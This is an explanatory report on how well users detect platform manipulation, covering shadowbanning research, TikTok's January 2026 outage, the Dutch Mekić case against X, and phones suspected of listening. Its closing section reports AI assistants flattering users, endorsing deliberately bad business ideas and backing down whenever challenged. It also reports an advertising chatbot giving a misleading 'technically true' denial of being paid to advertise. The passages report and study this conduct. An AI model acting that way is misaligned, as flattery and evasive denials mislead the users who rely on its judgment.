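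Critics thought the regulator had applied too narrow a standard. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran a company that audits AI systems, argued in TechCrunch in 2021 that anti-discrimination law had fallen behind research on measuring fairness. The dispute is largely about which differences a regression should adjust for. If many couples put the mortgage in the husband's name, the wives build up thinner credit histories and get lower limits, but the gap in limits disappears when the analysis compares only people with similar histories. This comparison is right for testing whether the bank judged equal records equally, but if the question is whether women ended up with less credit for reasons connected with being women, it removes part of what the analysis was meant to find.

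The department acknowledged that women and minorities in the United States still generally qualified for less credit, and at a higher cost, than white men, and it called for stronger lending laws. Its account of the regression does not list the variables or give a margin of error, so outsiders cannot judge how small a gap the analysis could have detected.

### Yelp and its advertisers

Business owners who accused Yelp of hiding good reviews after they refused to advertise lost in court, but their defeats are little evidence of whether Yelp did it. In *Levitt v. Yelp* (2014), a federal appeals court did not need to decide that question. It ruled that the alleged conduct would not have been extortion even if it had happened, because the owners had no right to have Yelp display their positive reviews.

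Statistical evidence addresses the accusation more directly. In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas studied filtered reviews of Boston restaurants and found no sign that Yelp's filter treated reviews of advertisers differently from reviews of other businesses. This is evidence against a general policy of punishing businesses that didn't pay, but it can't show what happened to a particular owner after a sales call, or rule out that a salesperson made a threat that Yelp never carried out.

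Business owners were often right that reviews had disappeared. Yelp's financial motive made their theory about the cause plausible, but it was not evidence that the company had acted on that motive.

### TikTok after its change of ownership

On January 22, 2026, a group of mostly American investors took control of TikTok's US business. They included Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of President Trump. Two days later, Alex Pretti, a protester against immigration enforcement, was fatally shot in Minneapolis. On January 25, a power failure at a data centre disrupted the app. Users who then had trouble posting about the shooting suspected the new owners were responsible.

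California Governor Gavin Newsom accused TikTok of suppressing criticism of Trump and began a review of whether it had broken state law, according to Reuters' *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026). TikTok blamed the outage. It said bugs were making some videos appear to have zero views even when people had watched them, according to Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026). If so, some creators were mistaken even in thinking that nobody had watched their videos.

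Reason (2026) noted that creators posting about HIV or being sick also reported zero views, which casts doubt on politics as the cause. Timing could explain why so many affected videos were about Minneapolis. The shooting there was the biggest news of the weekend, so people were posting about it when the app failed.

Eight academics tested the complaints systematically for Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). They tracked public videos containing the words "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement), "Alex Pretti" or "Renee Good", a woman an immigration agent had killed earlier that month. They compared these with videos mentioning "Trump" or "Epstein", and with videos mentioning "recipe" or "Oscar", subjects that nobody had accused TikTok of suppressing. The analysis covered more than 100,000 videos, according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence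 of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026).

The number of new TikTok videos on every subject dropped almost to zero on January 25, and posts about the shootings and immigration enforcement recovered about 24 hours later. Total views also fell for both political and non-political subjects, then began to rise again. This pattern doesn't fit large-scale suppression of political videos, which should have made them fall further than recipe videos or take longer to recover. There was no comparable fall on January 22, when the new owners took over.

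This is good evidence that the outage caused most of the trouble, but it does not settle some of the complaints. The researchers could not have detected whether TikTok suppressed a few posts. They also counted videos by keyword, so a fall in anti-Trump videos could have gone unnoticed if pro-Trump videos had increased at the same time. Some users said that TikTok was blocking the word "Epstein" in private messages, which the researchers could not see. The researchers also could not see users' feeds to check the claim that TikTok was recommending less politics.

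A TikTok spokeswoman said the company had not changed its algorithm since the takeover. Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the academics, told NHPR outsiders had no way to verify this. They could detect a drastic change, such as the removal of all political videos, but probably not a subtle one.

The academics also warned that false accusations could make real suppression more likely, an effect they call the "Suspect's Dividend". If a company expects people to accuse it of favouring the government whatever it does, it has less to lose by favouring it.

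### Testing for a political slant

Ibrahim and Girmay collected their TikTok data in April 2026, too late to show what had happened in January. As Section 4 described, they found no gap in reach between opposing political sides when they counted each account as one observation. They also checked how often the usual method, pooling hourly view counts, finds a false gap. They assigned accounts to the two sides at random, so any gap would be due to chance. Pooling still produced a statistically significant gap 95% of the time, while comparing accounts produced one about 4% of the time, close to the 5% expected by chance.

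Their result does not rule out suppression, because the margin of error is wide. Converted into a probability, the study's best estimate is that a randomly chosen pro-Trump account would get more views per follower than a randomly chosen anti-Trump account 54% of the time. That is close to an even split, but the margin of error runs from 33% to about 75%. The researchers had only 11 accounts for immigration enforcement, the subject of many of the January complaints, and drew no conclusion about it.

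Ibrahim and Girmay did find that videos from anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts received more likes, shares and saves per view than those from their opponents. A creator whose viewers respond this enthusiastically might reasonably wonder why more people aren't watching. Ibrahim and Girmay think an unusually engaged audience explains their data better than suppression does, though they accept that a platform could in principle demote videos that provoke strong reactions.

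*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments with fake accounts, which found that the app's main feed favoured Republican-aligned content. Because the researchers controlled the accounts' histories, the difference could not have come from real users' past habits. It could still have come from the supply of videos, if the two parties' supporters posted different kinds. The fake accounts were also new, so people who had used TikTok for years may have seen something else. PsyPost quoted Yasir Zaki, one of the researchers, as saying that the study "documents a pattern in outcomes, not intent".

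The best evidence about cause comes from experiments inside a platform. Ibrahim and Girmay cite a 2022 study by Huszár and others that used a group of Twitter users whom the company had randomly kept off its ranking algorithm. A comparison with other users showed that the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries studied. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the users explain this result. A user who suspected such a slant would have been right that it existed and that the algorithm contributed to it, but only Twitter could have set up the comparison. The experiment did not show that anyone at the company had wanted this outcome.

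### Phones that seem to listen

Many people believe their phones listen to conversations in order to choose advertisements. Their typical evidence is an advertisement for something they have just talked about but never searched for.

For *Panoptispy* (2018), a study of secret recording, Elleen Pan and colleagues examined the code of 17,260 Android apps, then ran many of them and inspected the data that left the phone. They found no app that secretly sent out sound from the microphone, but some sent images or recordings of the user's screen to other companies without telling the user.

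The study could not completely rule out that apps were listening. A program operated the apps, so it may not have triggered everything a person would. The researchers searched for audio, so they would have missed an app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only the text. They also did not test iPhones.

Companies have made conflicting statements about listening to conversations to target advertising. In 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that Cox Media Group, an American media company, was promoting a service called "Active Listening" that would target people based on what they said near their devices. The company later said it had never listened to conversations. Its sales material is evidence that somebody wanted to sell such a service, but not that the service worked as described.

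Advertisers can produce the same experience without a microphone. Suppose two friends meet in a café and one mentions a tent she looked up the night before. An advertising company that knows about her search, and can tell from location data that the two phones were together, may show the other friend an advertisement for tents. He never searched for one, so the conversation seems to be the only explanation. He may also be wrong that the conversation came first. He may have scrolled past a similar advertisement the day before without noticing it, and that may even be why tents came up.

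Coincidence also accounts for some matches. Suppose a person sees 100 advertisements a day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching something she recently talked about. The probability of at least one match is about 10% on any given day and 95% over 30 days, so almost everyone would have a match to tell friends about within a month. People don't usually mention the other advertisements, about 2,997 in this example, that matched nothing.

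A user could test the suspicion that phones listen to conversations to target advertisements by picking a product at random from a long list and talking about it near one phone, while keeping a similar phone in a quiet room. She would then count advertisements for that product on both phones, and repeat the test with other products. Picking at random matters because people tend to choose to talk about things that advertisers already know they like.

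People who believe their phones are listening are usually right that the advertisement matched the conversation, and often right that companies are using detailed information about them. But there is a lack of evidence that the phone's microphone picked up the conversation.

### Controls that do nothing

Users also sometimes fail to suspect a system when they should. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Control* (2018) by giving people a social media feed with settings that were supposed to change what it showed. Some settings worked and others behaved randomly. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not they worked. When the results were not what they expected, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings were random.

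Users' satisfaction is poor evidence that a feed is doing what they want, since a platform could reduce complaints by adding a slider that has no effect. Even if every complaint about a feed were correct, the feed could still have faults that nobody suspected, so the share of complaints that are correct can't show how many faults users miss.

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, link the placebo result to a wider tendency to trust what software reports. They describe KnowMe, a program that inferred personality traits from social media posts. Some users found its results more credible than their own account of themselves. Users who trust a program that much will probably not notice when its results about them are wrong.

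## Why are suspicions dismissed, and does dismissal silence people?

When users suspect a platform of manipulation, the company often tells them that nothing is wrong. The longest-running dispute of this kind is about shadowbanning. Users say platforms secretly hide their posts and platforms deny it, but both can be right because they define "shadowbanning" differently.

### Two meanings of one word

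*Dialing it Back* (Kojah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "shadowban" to 2001, when moderators of the website Something Awful began limiting the reach of people who joined its forums to harass others. In the original sense, a shadowbanned user can see her own posts but nobody else can. As platforms grew and began ranking posts, people started using the word for any undisclosed cut in visibility.

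The difference between these meanings makes misleading denials possible. If a platform moves a user's posts to the bottom of her followers' feeds, it has shadowbanned her in the newer sense but not in the older one. EastMojo's *What is shadowbanning* (2022) notes that Instagram, Facebook and Twitter generally deny shadowbanning by referring to the older meaning. They attribute individual complaints to glitches, dull posts or chance.

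Most platforms admit to what critics call "shadowbanning" or "suppression", but under other names. According to Inforrm (2022), Facebook and Instagram acknowledged in 2018 that they reduced engagement with "borderline" content, which nearly breaks their rules. YouTube, Twitter, LinkedIn and TikTok later announced similar policies. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, is reluctant to call such content "borderline" and finds the critics' terms more compelling.

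### What Instagram denied and later disclosed

Cotter (2020), in *Critical Algorithmic Literacy*, describes how Instagram responded to influencers, people who earn money from their following. In a 2017 post, the company blamed a glitch for their loss of reach, said it lacked the resources to fix it, and mostly advised them on how to make good content. In 2018 it told the news site TechCrunch that shadowbanning was not real.

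Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, repeated in 2020 that "Shadowbanning is not a thing". He said that followers could see a person's posts if they kept scrolling, and that nobody was guaranteed a place on the Explore page, which recommends posts from accounts people don't follow. Cotter accepts that both points were true. But neither addressed whether Instagram lowered some posts on purpose, and the company did limit who could find certain posts. It hid recent posts from searches for some hashtags, including #snowstorm, because users had reported some of those posts. This would have hidden harmless photographs of blizzards too.

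In December 2022 Instagram announced that a page called Account Status would let users check whether their posts or profile had become ineligible for recommendation, and appeal if so. Kojah and colleagues describe an argument that this made Instagram more open but also gave shadowbanning a new name, "non-recommendable".

*‘Sexy jail’ and performative transparency* (Are, 2026) surveyed pole dancers, who had provided some of the first examples of shadowbanning on Instagram. The dancers found that Instagram's Account Status tool showed them that a violation had been detected but didn't help them avoid another or give them a meaningful way to challenge the decision. Because this group has unusually frequent disputes, the survey can't show how well the tool works for most people.

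Leaked documents have also confirmed some hidden restrictions. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* (Nicholas, 2022) recounts how The Intercept obtained TikTok policies requiring moderators to keep certain videos out of the main feed. These included videos showing people with "too many wrinkles" or an "abnormal body shape", and homes that looked run-down. The policies were in use until at least late 2019, and TikTok said it had retired them. Affected creators could not have learned about these policies from the public rules.

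### How many people believe it has happened to them?

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, surveyed 1,006 social media users in the United States, and 9.2% said a platform had shadowbanned them. They named Facebook most often (8.1%), followed by Twitter (4.1%), Instagram (3.8%) and TikTok (3.2%).

Thakur reports in *New CDT research on "Shadowbanning"* that these users were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic or non-cisgender. They most often thought the reason was their political views (39%) or their positions on social issues (29%).

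Many more people believe that platforms suppress somebody. In a June 2020 Pew Research Center survey (2020), 37% of American adults thought it very likely that social media sites intentionally censor political views they find objectionable, and 36% thought it somewhat likely. Among Republicans, 90% thought it at least somewhat likely. People can hold this suspicion without having had a post hidden.

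### What researchers found when they checked

Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, looked for three restrictions on Twitter that outsiders could test:

- Suggestion ban: Twitter leaves the account out of the suggestions it shows while someone types a name.
- Search ban: the account does not appear in search results, even for its exact username.
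- Ghost ban: a notice that the tweet is unavailable replaces it in a conversation.

In April 2020 their software checked more than 2.5 million profiles. It started from four groups of accounts and followed their replies and retweets to other users. It found restrictions on 2.34% of the profiles it reached from randomly chosen accounts, 1.97% from suspected bots, 0.74% from famous accounts and 0.50% from members of the French parliament. The real figures could be higher, because Twitter may have used restrictions the software could not detect.

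Twitter had blamed bugs for account restrictions in 2018. The researchers reasoned that a bug would affect users at random, so restricted accounts would be spread evenly, but they found them in clusters. In one network of 703 accounts, Twitter had restricted 45.4%. A user who had interacted with a restricted account was nearly four times as likely to be restricted too.

The clustering is strong evidence against a purely random fault, but it doesn't show whether Twitter meant to restrict these particular people. A bug that affected accounts with something in common, such as a language, could also produce clusters. So could a deliberate rule. Nicholas points out that Twitter said in 2018 that it judged accounts partly by who followed and interacted with them.

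Other researchers found less shadowbanning. Ibrahim and Girmay cite a 2023 study by Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, who repeatedly tested about 25,000 American Twitter accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and mostly affected accounts that behaved like bots.

Nicholas compares the one in 40 Twitter accounts that the French team found restricted with the one in 25 American Twitter users who believed they had been restricted. The rates are close, but they don't show that users are usually right. The survey asked about any time in the past, while the French team's software checked a single month. Nobody tested the respondents' accounts either, so the users who believed they were restricted and the users who were could be almost entirely different people.

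### Ninety-four thousand suspicions on Reddit

Reddit offers a rare chance to check suspicions against the facts. The site uses shadowbans in the original sense, and a bot on its r/ShadowBan forum tells anyone who posts there whether they are shadowbanned. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, counted 94,173 posts there by 52,539 people in the forum's first decade. Only 3,247 of the posts (3.4%) came from shadowbanned accounts.

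The other 96.6% were not all baseless. People could post for any reason, including curiosity. Reddit also removes individual posts without telling their authors, and the bot lists any recent removals. A user whose posts had vanished might therefore have been right that Reddit was hiding something she wrote, even though she was wrong about a ban on her account.

The researchers also asked 500 people why they had suspected a shadowban. The most common reason, given by 16%, was that their posts got less engagement than they expected. Another 10.6% mentioned a removed post, and 5.5% had written something they thought was controversial. Only 2.7% said that their profile had been invisible to another person or in a private browser window. Some described technical faults that a shadowban could not have caused.

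A fall in engagement is poor evidence of a restriction because engagement often falls for other reasons. Suppose a platform restricts 20 of its 1,000 users, and all 20 lose views. If 20% of the other 980 also lose views for ordinary reasons, that adds 196 more. Only 20 of the 216 users who lost views, or about 9%, were restricted.

Now suppose all 216 search for their exact username from another account. If the search fails for the 20 restricted users and, because of glitches, for 1% of the others, about 22 people won't find their accounts, and about 91% of them will be right to suspect a restriction. Ibrahim and Girmay report that in the CDT survey, 44% of people who thought a platform had shadowbanned them had relied on a drop in engagement, and 42% had checked from a second account.

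### Danny Mekić's case against X

Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, had more than 20,000 followers and paid for a Premium account on X. On October 11, 2023, he posted about criticism of an EU proposal to scan private chats for child abuse material. Two days later, other users told him they could no longer find his account.

He emailed X the same day to say that people who did not already follow him could not find him by typing his name. According to the judgment of the Court of Amsterdam (2024), X sent an automatic reply on October 15 that referred him to its help pages. On October 24 he filed a claim without a lawyer, under a simplified European procedure for small claims. In January 2024, three months after his first email, X's representative confirmed that his post had triggered a temporary restriction. X had since decided that the post did not break its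 rules.

The restriction had kept Mekić's account out of name suggestions and his posts out of search results and the timelines of people who did not follow him. X argued that he could still use the main features of the service and that its terms allowed it to limit the rest. The judge ruled that those terms were unfair to consumers and that X had broken its contract. He awarded Mekić the $1.87 he had asked for, a share of his subscription fee. He also ordered X to give Mekić a proper point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day it failed to comply.

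The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users about restrictions on their posts and give the reasons. The judge found that X had not done this but refused to issue a formal declaration saying so, because Mekić had learned the reasons by then and had not shown any further harm.

Mekić was right that X had hidden his account. X said it used automated software to look for posts associated with child sexual exploitation, and the software had apparently flagged a post about a law against it. The record points to this cause, though someone in his position might also have suspected X of censoring a critic of the EU.

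Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, explains why few users could repeat this success. Anyone can show that an account is missing from search by typing its name, but a user whose posts X had merely moved lower in other people's feeds would have had no comparable proof. Universiteit Leiden (2025) quotes the successful claimant, Mekić, a PhD student there, as saying it was "bittersweet" to be treated as a champion for exercising ordinary rights.

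### The case for keeping restrictions secret

Platforms have some good reasons for not telling users about restrictions. A spammer who learns that a site has banned her can open a new account within minutes, but one who thinks her posts are still visible may keep using the old one. Nicholas gives the example of an extremist who posts every misspelling of a racial slur to see which gets past the filter. A notice after each failure would help him find one that works. In the CDT survey, 81% of social media users thought shadowbanning could sometimes be justified.

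This argument supports secrecy about particular decisions better than denial of the whole practice. Nicholas argues that skilled abusers already know about shadowbanning, so a platform can admit to it without helping them much. He would limit shadowbanning to people looking for weaknesses in the moderation system and have platforms publish the circumstances in which they use it.

Mekić also sued for access to the data X held about him, and X blacked out large parts of its internal moderation notes. A Dutch appeal court read the full notes and considered X's objections to disclosure one at a time, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). The court rejected most of them because X could not explain how showing Mekić the labels on his account would help anyone evade its systems. But it let X withhold the exact times of automated actions, because bots could use them to learn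 how quickly X's defences respond.

Secrecy also has a drawback when the author is not a spammer, because people are unlikely to learn from a penalty they don't know about. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, in which filtering offensive posts did not change how people behaved. The paper also describes a study of Facebook by Horta Ribeiro and others. When Facebook removed a comment and told its author, the author became less likely to post similar comments, but hiding a comment had no significant effect. Because removal and notice came together, the study can't show which of them mattered.

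### Black box gaslighting

Cotter calls it "black box gaslighting" when a platform uses its authority to make users doubt what they know about its algorithm. Gaslighting usually means manipulating someone into distrusting their own memory or perception, but in Cotter's sense a platform can do it unintentionally, and even when the user's theory is wrong. The harm is that the platform leads users to abandon what they observed and doesn't explain it.

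The concept rests on a distinction between what an algorithm can do and what it does to a particular person. Instagram's engineers know far more about the system's design, but an influencer may know more about its effects on her own account. For example, she may know that a post reached nobody through hashtags when similar posts had reached hundreds, a result that a statement about the design does not explain.

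The evidence comes from online discussions and interviews with influencers. Cotter's later article *Shadowbanning is not a thing* gives the number of interviewees as 17. About half of them believed in shadowbanning, and many thought it had happened to them. One, called Emily, had used a second account to look for her own posts under the hashtags she used. Sometimes they appeared, but often they didn't, and she told Cotter that she still was not sure.

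Another, Lacey, worked at a social media marketing company where colleagues had tried to work out what caused shadowbans. They suspected that Instagram penalised people who used the same hashtags on every photo. After Instagram's denial, Lacey concluded that shadowbanning was probably not real. This is direct evidence that a denial can change a user's mind. She may have been right to change it, since Instagram knew more than she did and the theory about repeated hashtags may have been false.

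*Platform gaslighting*, a later study of Meta and TikTok, applies a similar idea to content moderation generally. It draws on 36 sets of interviews and six public statements, and argues that the companies' messages routinely contradict users' experience and evidence. In the CDT research, too, people who believed a platform had shadowbanned them often said its public denials made them feel gaslit. These studies show how users feel about denials, but without the platforms' records, the researchers could not determine how often the denials were false.

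### Does a denial prove anything?

An obvious objection to the idea of black box gaslighting is that if a user treats a company's admission as proof of suppression and its denial as proof of a cover-up, nothing the company says can count against her theory.

The objection is right about denials. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that a platform is suppressing her posts, and that it would deny this 95% of the time if it were true and 99% of the time if it were not. After a denial, she should lower her estimate only to 9.6%. The denial is not evidence of guilt, but it should not reassure her much either, because guilty and innocent companies both usually deny.

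She can avoid the trap by saying in advance what would change her mind. If she claims that people who don't follow her can't find her account by searching for its exact name, a friend can check that in seconds, whereas any result is compatible with "Instagram is against me." Mekić's complaint was also specific enough to check, which is partly why X could not dismiss it as a matter of opinion.

The same standard can distinguish gaslighting from an honest correction. A company corrects a user fairly if it addresses the effect she reported and gives her a way to check the answer. Mosseri's 2020 statement did neither. Account Status partly does both, although Instagram decides what the feature shows.

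Suchow and colleagues model a user's suspicion as a network of beliefs about causes and effects, including the belief that the platform uses shadowbans. A company might reduce suspicion by ending shadowbans, or by announcing that it doesn't use them and changing nothing else, so a fall in complaints after a denial isn't evidence that the platform has changed.

### Users who try to prove suppression

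Proving suppression takes time, which is often scarcest for the people with the most at stake. Kojah and colleagues combined a diary study with interviews of eight creators from groups including women, pole dancers, plus-size people and LGBTQIA+ people. The creators described the emotional strain of uncertainty, effort wasted on the wrong remedies, and the work of helping one another. Their efforts didn't remove the uncertainty or make their income secure.

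A 2018 American law made platforms liable for facilitating sex trafficking and sex work. The researchers say platforms responded by restricting nudity and sexual expression widely, which affected athletes and sex educators as well as sex workers. A pole dancer who suspects that Instagram limits her videos can therefore point to a plausible reason, though she still needs evidence about her own account.

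The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* describes how some marginalised users tested one another's suspicions and reported the results, a practice the researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation". Samuel Mayworm, one of the researchers, urges platforms to validate users' experiences instead of denying that they suppress content.

A platform can acknowledge that a user's view count has dropped sharply without accepting the user's explanation. Ibrahim and Girmay cite interview studies in which users treated a gap in views between two similar posts as proof of a shadowban, although such gaps can have other causes. Confirming every suspicion would therefore mislead people as much as denying every one.

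### When other users do the dismissing

Friends, colleagues and strangers on a forum can be more persuasive than a company when they doubt a user's suspicion because, unlike the company, they usually have no interest in ending the accusation. They may tell the user that she is paranoid, that her posts are boring or that she has misunderstood a setting.

*TikTok isn’t censoring anyone and the social media industry has to stop*, from the industry newsletter Future Social, is a public example of dismissal. It argues that an outage, a glitch, a moderation mistake and a deliberate demotion all look the same to a user, so feeling suppressed is not proof of censorship. The argument is sound, but it undermines the headline, because outsiders who can't tell these causes apart also can't know that TikTok isn't censoring anyone.

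In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about the sort of person she is. In one of Fricker's examples, from *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge correctly suspects that Ripley has killed her partner, but the partner's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition.

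Doubting a user can be reasonable. Anyone who told the people posting on r/ShadowBan that their accounts probably had no ban would have been right 96.6% of the time. Doubt is unjust when it depends on who the user is, as when someone accepts a screenshot from a male software engineer but dismisses the same screenshot from a pole dancer. Researchers could test for this by showing people identical reports under different names and asking how believable each report is. The studies of shadowbanning above did not do this, so they can't establish how much of the doubt that marginalised users meet is due to prejudice.

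Another philosopher, Kristie Dotson, described in 2011 how such treatment can silence people. In what she calls testimonial smothering, a speaker leaves out part of what she knows because she expects her audience will not understand or accept it. A creator might tell her friends she is taking a break from Instagram and never mention that she thinks it hides her posts. Interview studies of people who believe in shadowbanning will rarely include someone like her, because researchers mostly find people willing to talk about it.

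### Does "conspiracy theory" work as a put-down?

People who doubt a suspicion sometimes call it a conspiracy theory. Experiments suggest that this label has little effect on whether people believe an idea, though many assume that it discredits the idea.

In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016), Michael Wood tested whether calling a claim a "conspiracy theory" makes people less likely to believe it. In one experiment, 150 people rated how likely various historical and speculative claims were to be true. They rated the claims no lower when Wood called them "conspiracy theories" than when he called them "ideas". In another, 802 people read a news article about an invented political scandal. Those who saw the accusations called a conspiracy theory believed them about as much as those who saw them called corruption allegations. Wood had expected an effect. He suggested that films and television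 may have made conspiracy theories seem glamorous, or that overuse had weakened the term.

Later experiments by Karen Douglas, Jan-Willem van Prooijen and Robbie Sutton, published in 2022, also found little sign that calling a claim a conspiracy theory made people believe it less. Their results suggested instead that people mostly use the label because they already disbelieve the claim.

The label could still discourage people from speaking. Anthony Lantian and colleagues, in *Stigmatized Beliefs* (2018), had people in France write either for or against conspiracy theories about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Those who wrote in support expected others to think worse of them and were more afraid of social exclusion. So a user might keep believing that a platform hides her posts but stop saying so. Neither set of experiments concerned algorithms, though, and a complaint about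 Instagram's hashtags carries much less stigma than a claim that a terrorist attack was staged.

### From dismissal to silence

According to the argument that dismissal silences users, a user reports a suspicion, somebody dismisses it, she loses confidence or fears ridicule, and she says nothing the next time. For algorithms, researchers have evidence mainly about the middle of this sequence. Cotter's interviews show that some users lose confidence after a company's denial, and the CDT interviews show that others feel isolated and targeted.

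The studies above did not measure whether people report fewer faults after someone dismisses their suspicions. The claim that they do relies on research into other subjects. The best-known theory is the "spiral of silence", which Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in the 1970s. It holds that people keep quiet when they think most others disagree, which makes their view seem even rarer and discourages more people from expressing it.

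A 2018 review by Jörg Matthes and colleagues combined 66 studies of the spiral of silence, the theory that people keep quiet when they think others disagree with them. Across more than 27,000 participants, the correlation between feeling that others agreed and being willing to speak was about 0.10, which accounts for only about 1% of the differences in people's willingness to speak. If the same is true of suspicions about algorithms, dismissal may silence a few users, but most would probably speak or stay quiet for other reasons.

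Researchers also need to distinguish people who go quiet because their suspicions were dismissed from those who go quiet because they suspect suppression. Creators who believe that a platform penalises a subject may avoid it, even if everyone they know agrees with them. This self-censorship is a reason to worry about shadowbanning, but it does not show that denials or sceptical friends stop people from voicing their suspicions. An experiment could isolate the effect of dismissal by having people report a fault, randomly giving them a dismissive or a respectful answer, and counting how many in each group report the next fault.

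### When denial makes people louder

Some people respond to denials by talking more. In July 2018 Vice reported that Twitter's search bar was not suggesting the names of several prominent Republicans. Twitter said a bug had affected hundreds of thousands of users across the political spectrum. Many conservatives did not accept this explanation. In the later CDT survey, Republicans were still significantly more likely than others to believe that a platform had shadowbanned them. Donald Trump complained about shadowbanning in his speech near the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Florida passed a law that year against secretly reducing the visibility of political candidates' posts, but a judge blocked it before it took effect.

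Nicholas argues that when platforms give no reliable information, people reach their own conclusions, often that they are being persecuted. In his interviews, users described a mysterious group punishing them for breaking rules they did not know existed. He worries that such distrust benefits networks that reject moderation altogether, such as Gab, which is popular with the far right.

This account is plausible, but the evidence doesn't show that the denials caused the distrust. Nicholas acknowledges that before Vice published its story, many conservatives believed Twitter was suppressing them. People who already distrust a company are more likely to reject its denials and to seek out others who feel the same. To show that denials push people into groups that share their distrust, researchers would need to track users over time, starting before they hear a denial.

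Joining a group that shares a suspicion does not necessarily make the suspicion harder to correct. Members of Reddit's conspiracy community have no agreed way to find out whether an algorithm is working against them. On r/ShadowBan, however, a bot checks whether users have been shadowbanned and tells most of them that they have not. Suchow and colleagues did not report how many users believed the bot, but more than 52,000 people asked publicly.

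## Do users notice when an assistant flatters or steers them?

Users can't use a bot to check whether an assistant is flattering them, because this kind of sycophancy happens in conversations that nobody else sees. A Reddit user can check with a bot whether the site has banned her account, since everyone who looks gets the same answer.

### From a shared feed to a private conversation

Many of the tests in earlier sections worked because people could look at the same thing. Anyone could upload the picture of Obama and McConnell to Twitter and get the same crop. An assistant writes a new answer for each user, so two people who ask about their own business plans have nothing in common to compare. To help each other, they would have to share their questions as well as their answers, and people often ask assistants about things they would not post publicly.

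Answers also vary from one try to the next, because the software picks its words partly at random. Suppose an assistant praises a weak business plan half the time and criticises it the other half, whoever it belongs to. A user asks about it once as her own plan and once as a rival's. There is a 1 in 4 chance that the assistant will praise "her" plan and criticise the "rival's", which would look like flattery. If she asks five times each way, starting a new conversation every time, the chance that it will praise "her" plan all five times and criticise the "rival's" all five times is only 1 in 1,024.

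Users can ask an assistant about its motives, which they can't do with a feed, but its answers are weak evidence. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that worked product advertisements into its replies. When one participant asked whether it was being paid to advertise, it answered no, which the participant later complained was misleading but "technically true". An assistant generates statements about its motives the same way it generates any other text, and whoever deploys it may have instructed it to hide them. A confession is also weak evidence, since an assistant that agrees too readily may agree when a user accuses it of flattery.

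### Tests that Reddit users describe

Some users have found ways to test assistants despite these problems. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied discussions on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. They collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from July to December 2025.

The cue users mentioned most readily was stock praise, such as an opening line calling a routine question brilliant. Many found it more irritating than harmful. Such praise is a poor guide to the rest of the answer, because an assistant can follow a silly compliment with accurate advice.

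Other users ran tests. One, who was relying on ChatGPT to help build a startup, proposed ideas with deliberately bad business logic, and ChatGPT supported them all. This is a good test because the user knows what the answer should be. Mixing in some sound ideas would make it better, because the user could then see whether the assistant is any more enthusiastic about good ideas than bad ones.

Another user noticed that ChatGPT backed down whenever they objected, even though they knew their objections were sometimes wrong. Anyone can test for this by objecting to an answer they know is right.

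Some people posed as someone else. One played an irrational, hostile person, and ChatGPT accepted what the character said without criticism. A writer could similarly submit her essay once as her own and once as a stranger's. The assistant might reasonably be gentler with an author than with a third party, so comparing the faults it finds each time would be more useful than comparing its tone.

Users also compared ChatGPT with other assistants, search results, books and its own earlier versions. Some reported that Claude or Gemini criticised work that ChatGPT had praised. Such a disagreement shows that at least one assistant's verdict is unreliable, but the harsher one isn't necessarily right. One user switched to Grok partly because it had called an offensive joke rude, which is evidence of bluntness rather than accuracy. Comparisons with earlier versions are weaker when users rely on memory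 instead of saved answers.

Another method was to reframe the question. One user advised against telling ChatGPT that you felt unwell after eating a banana and asking whether bananas are an allergen, because they said it would encourage the fear. They recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead. But the second question leaves out the symptom, so a doctor would also answer the two differently. A fairer test would mention the symptom both times and change only the opinion, from "I'm sure it's an allergy" to "I doubt it's an allergy". This swap test would check whether the answer changes with what the user seems to want to hear.

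These accounts show that some people can detect sycophancy, but not how many do, because users who didn't notice it had no reason to post a complaint.

The study also gives only rough estimates of how common each opinion was. It found that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy and about 10% expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour. The researchers got these figures by matching words against lists, so a sarcastic comment about ChatGPT's "wonderful" advice could count as praise. Their 73 search terms, taken from academic papers, included "letter", "press" and "conversation", so the collection probably contains many comments about other things.

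Users disagreed about why ChatGPT behaved this way. Some blamed training on human ratings, some blamed a business decision to keep people talking, and some blamed users for rewarding agreement. Their tests could not show which explanation was right, because an assistant would support a bad business plan under any of the three.

### Two chatbots that most students could not tell apart

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice sycophancy when nobody has told them to look for it. They recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to fix two programs, one that predicted which people had high incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each program.

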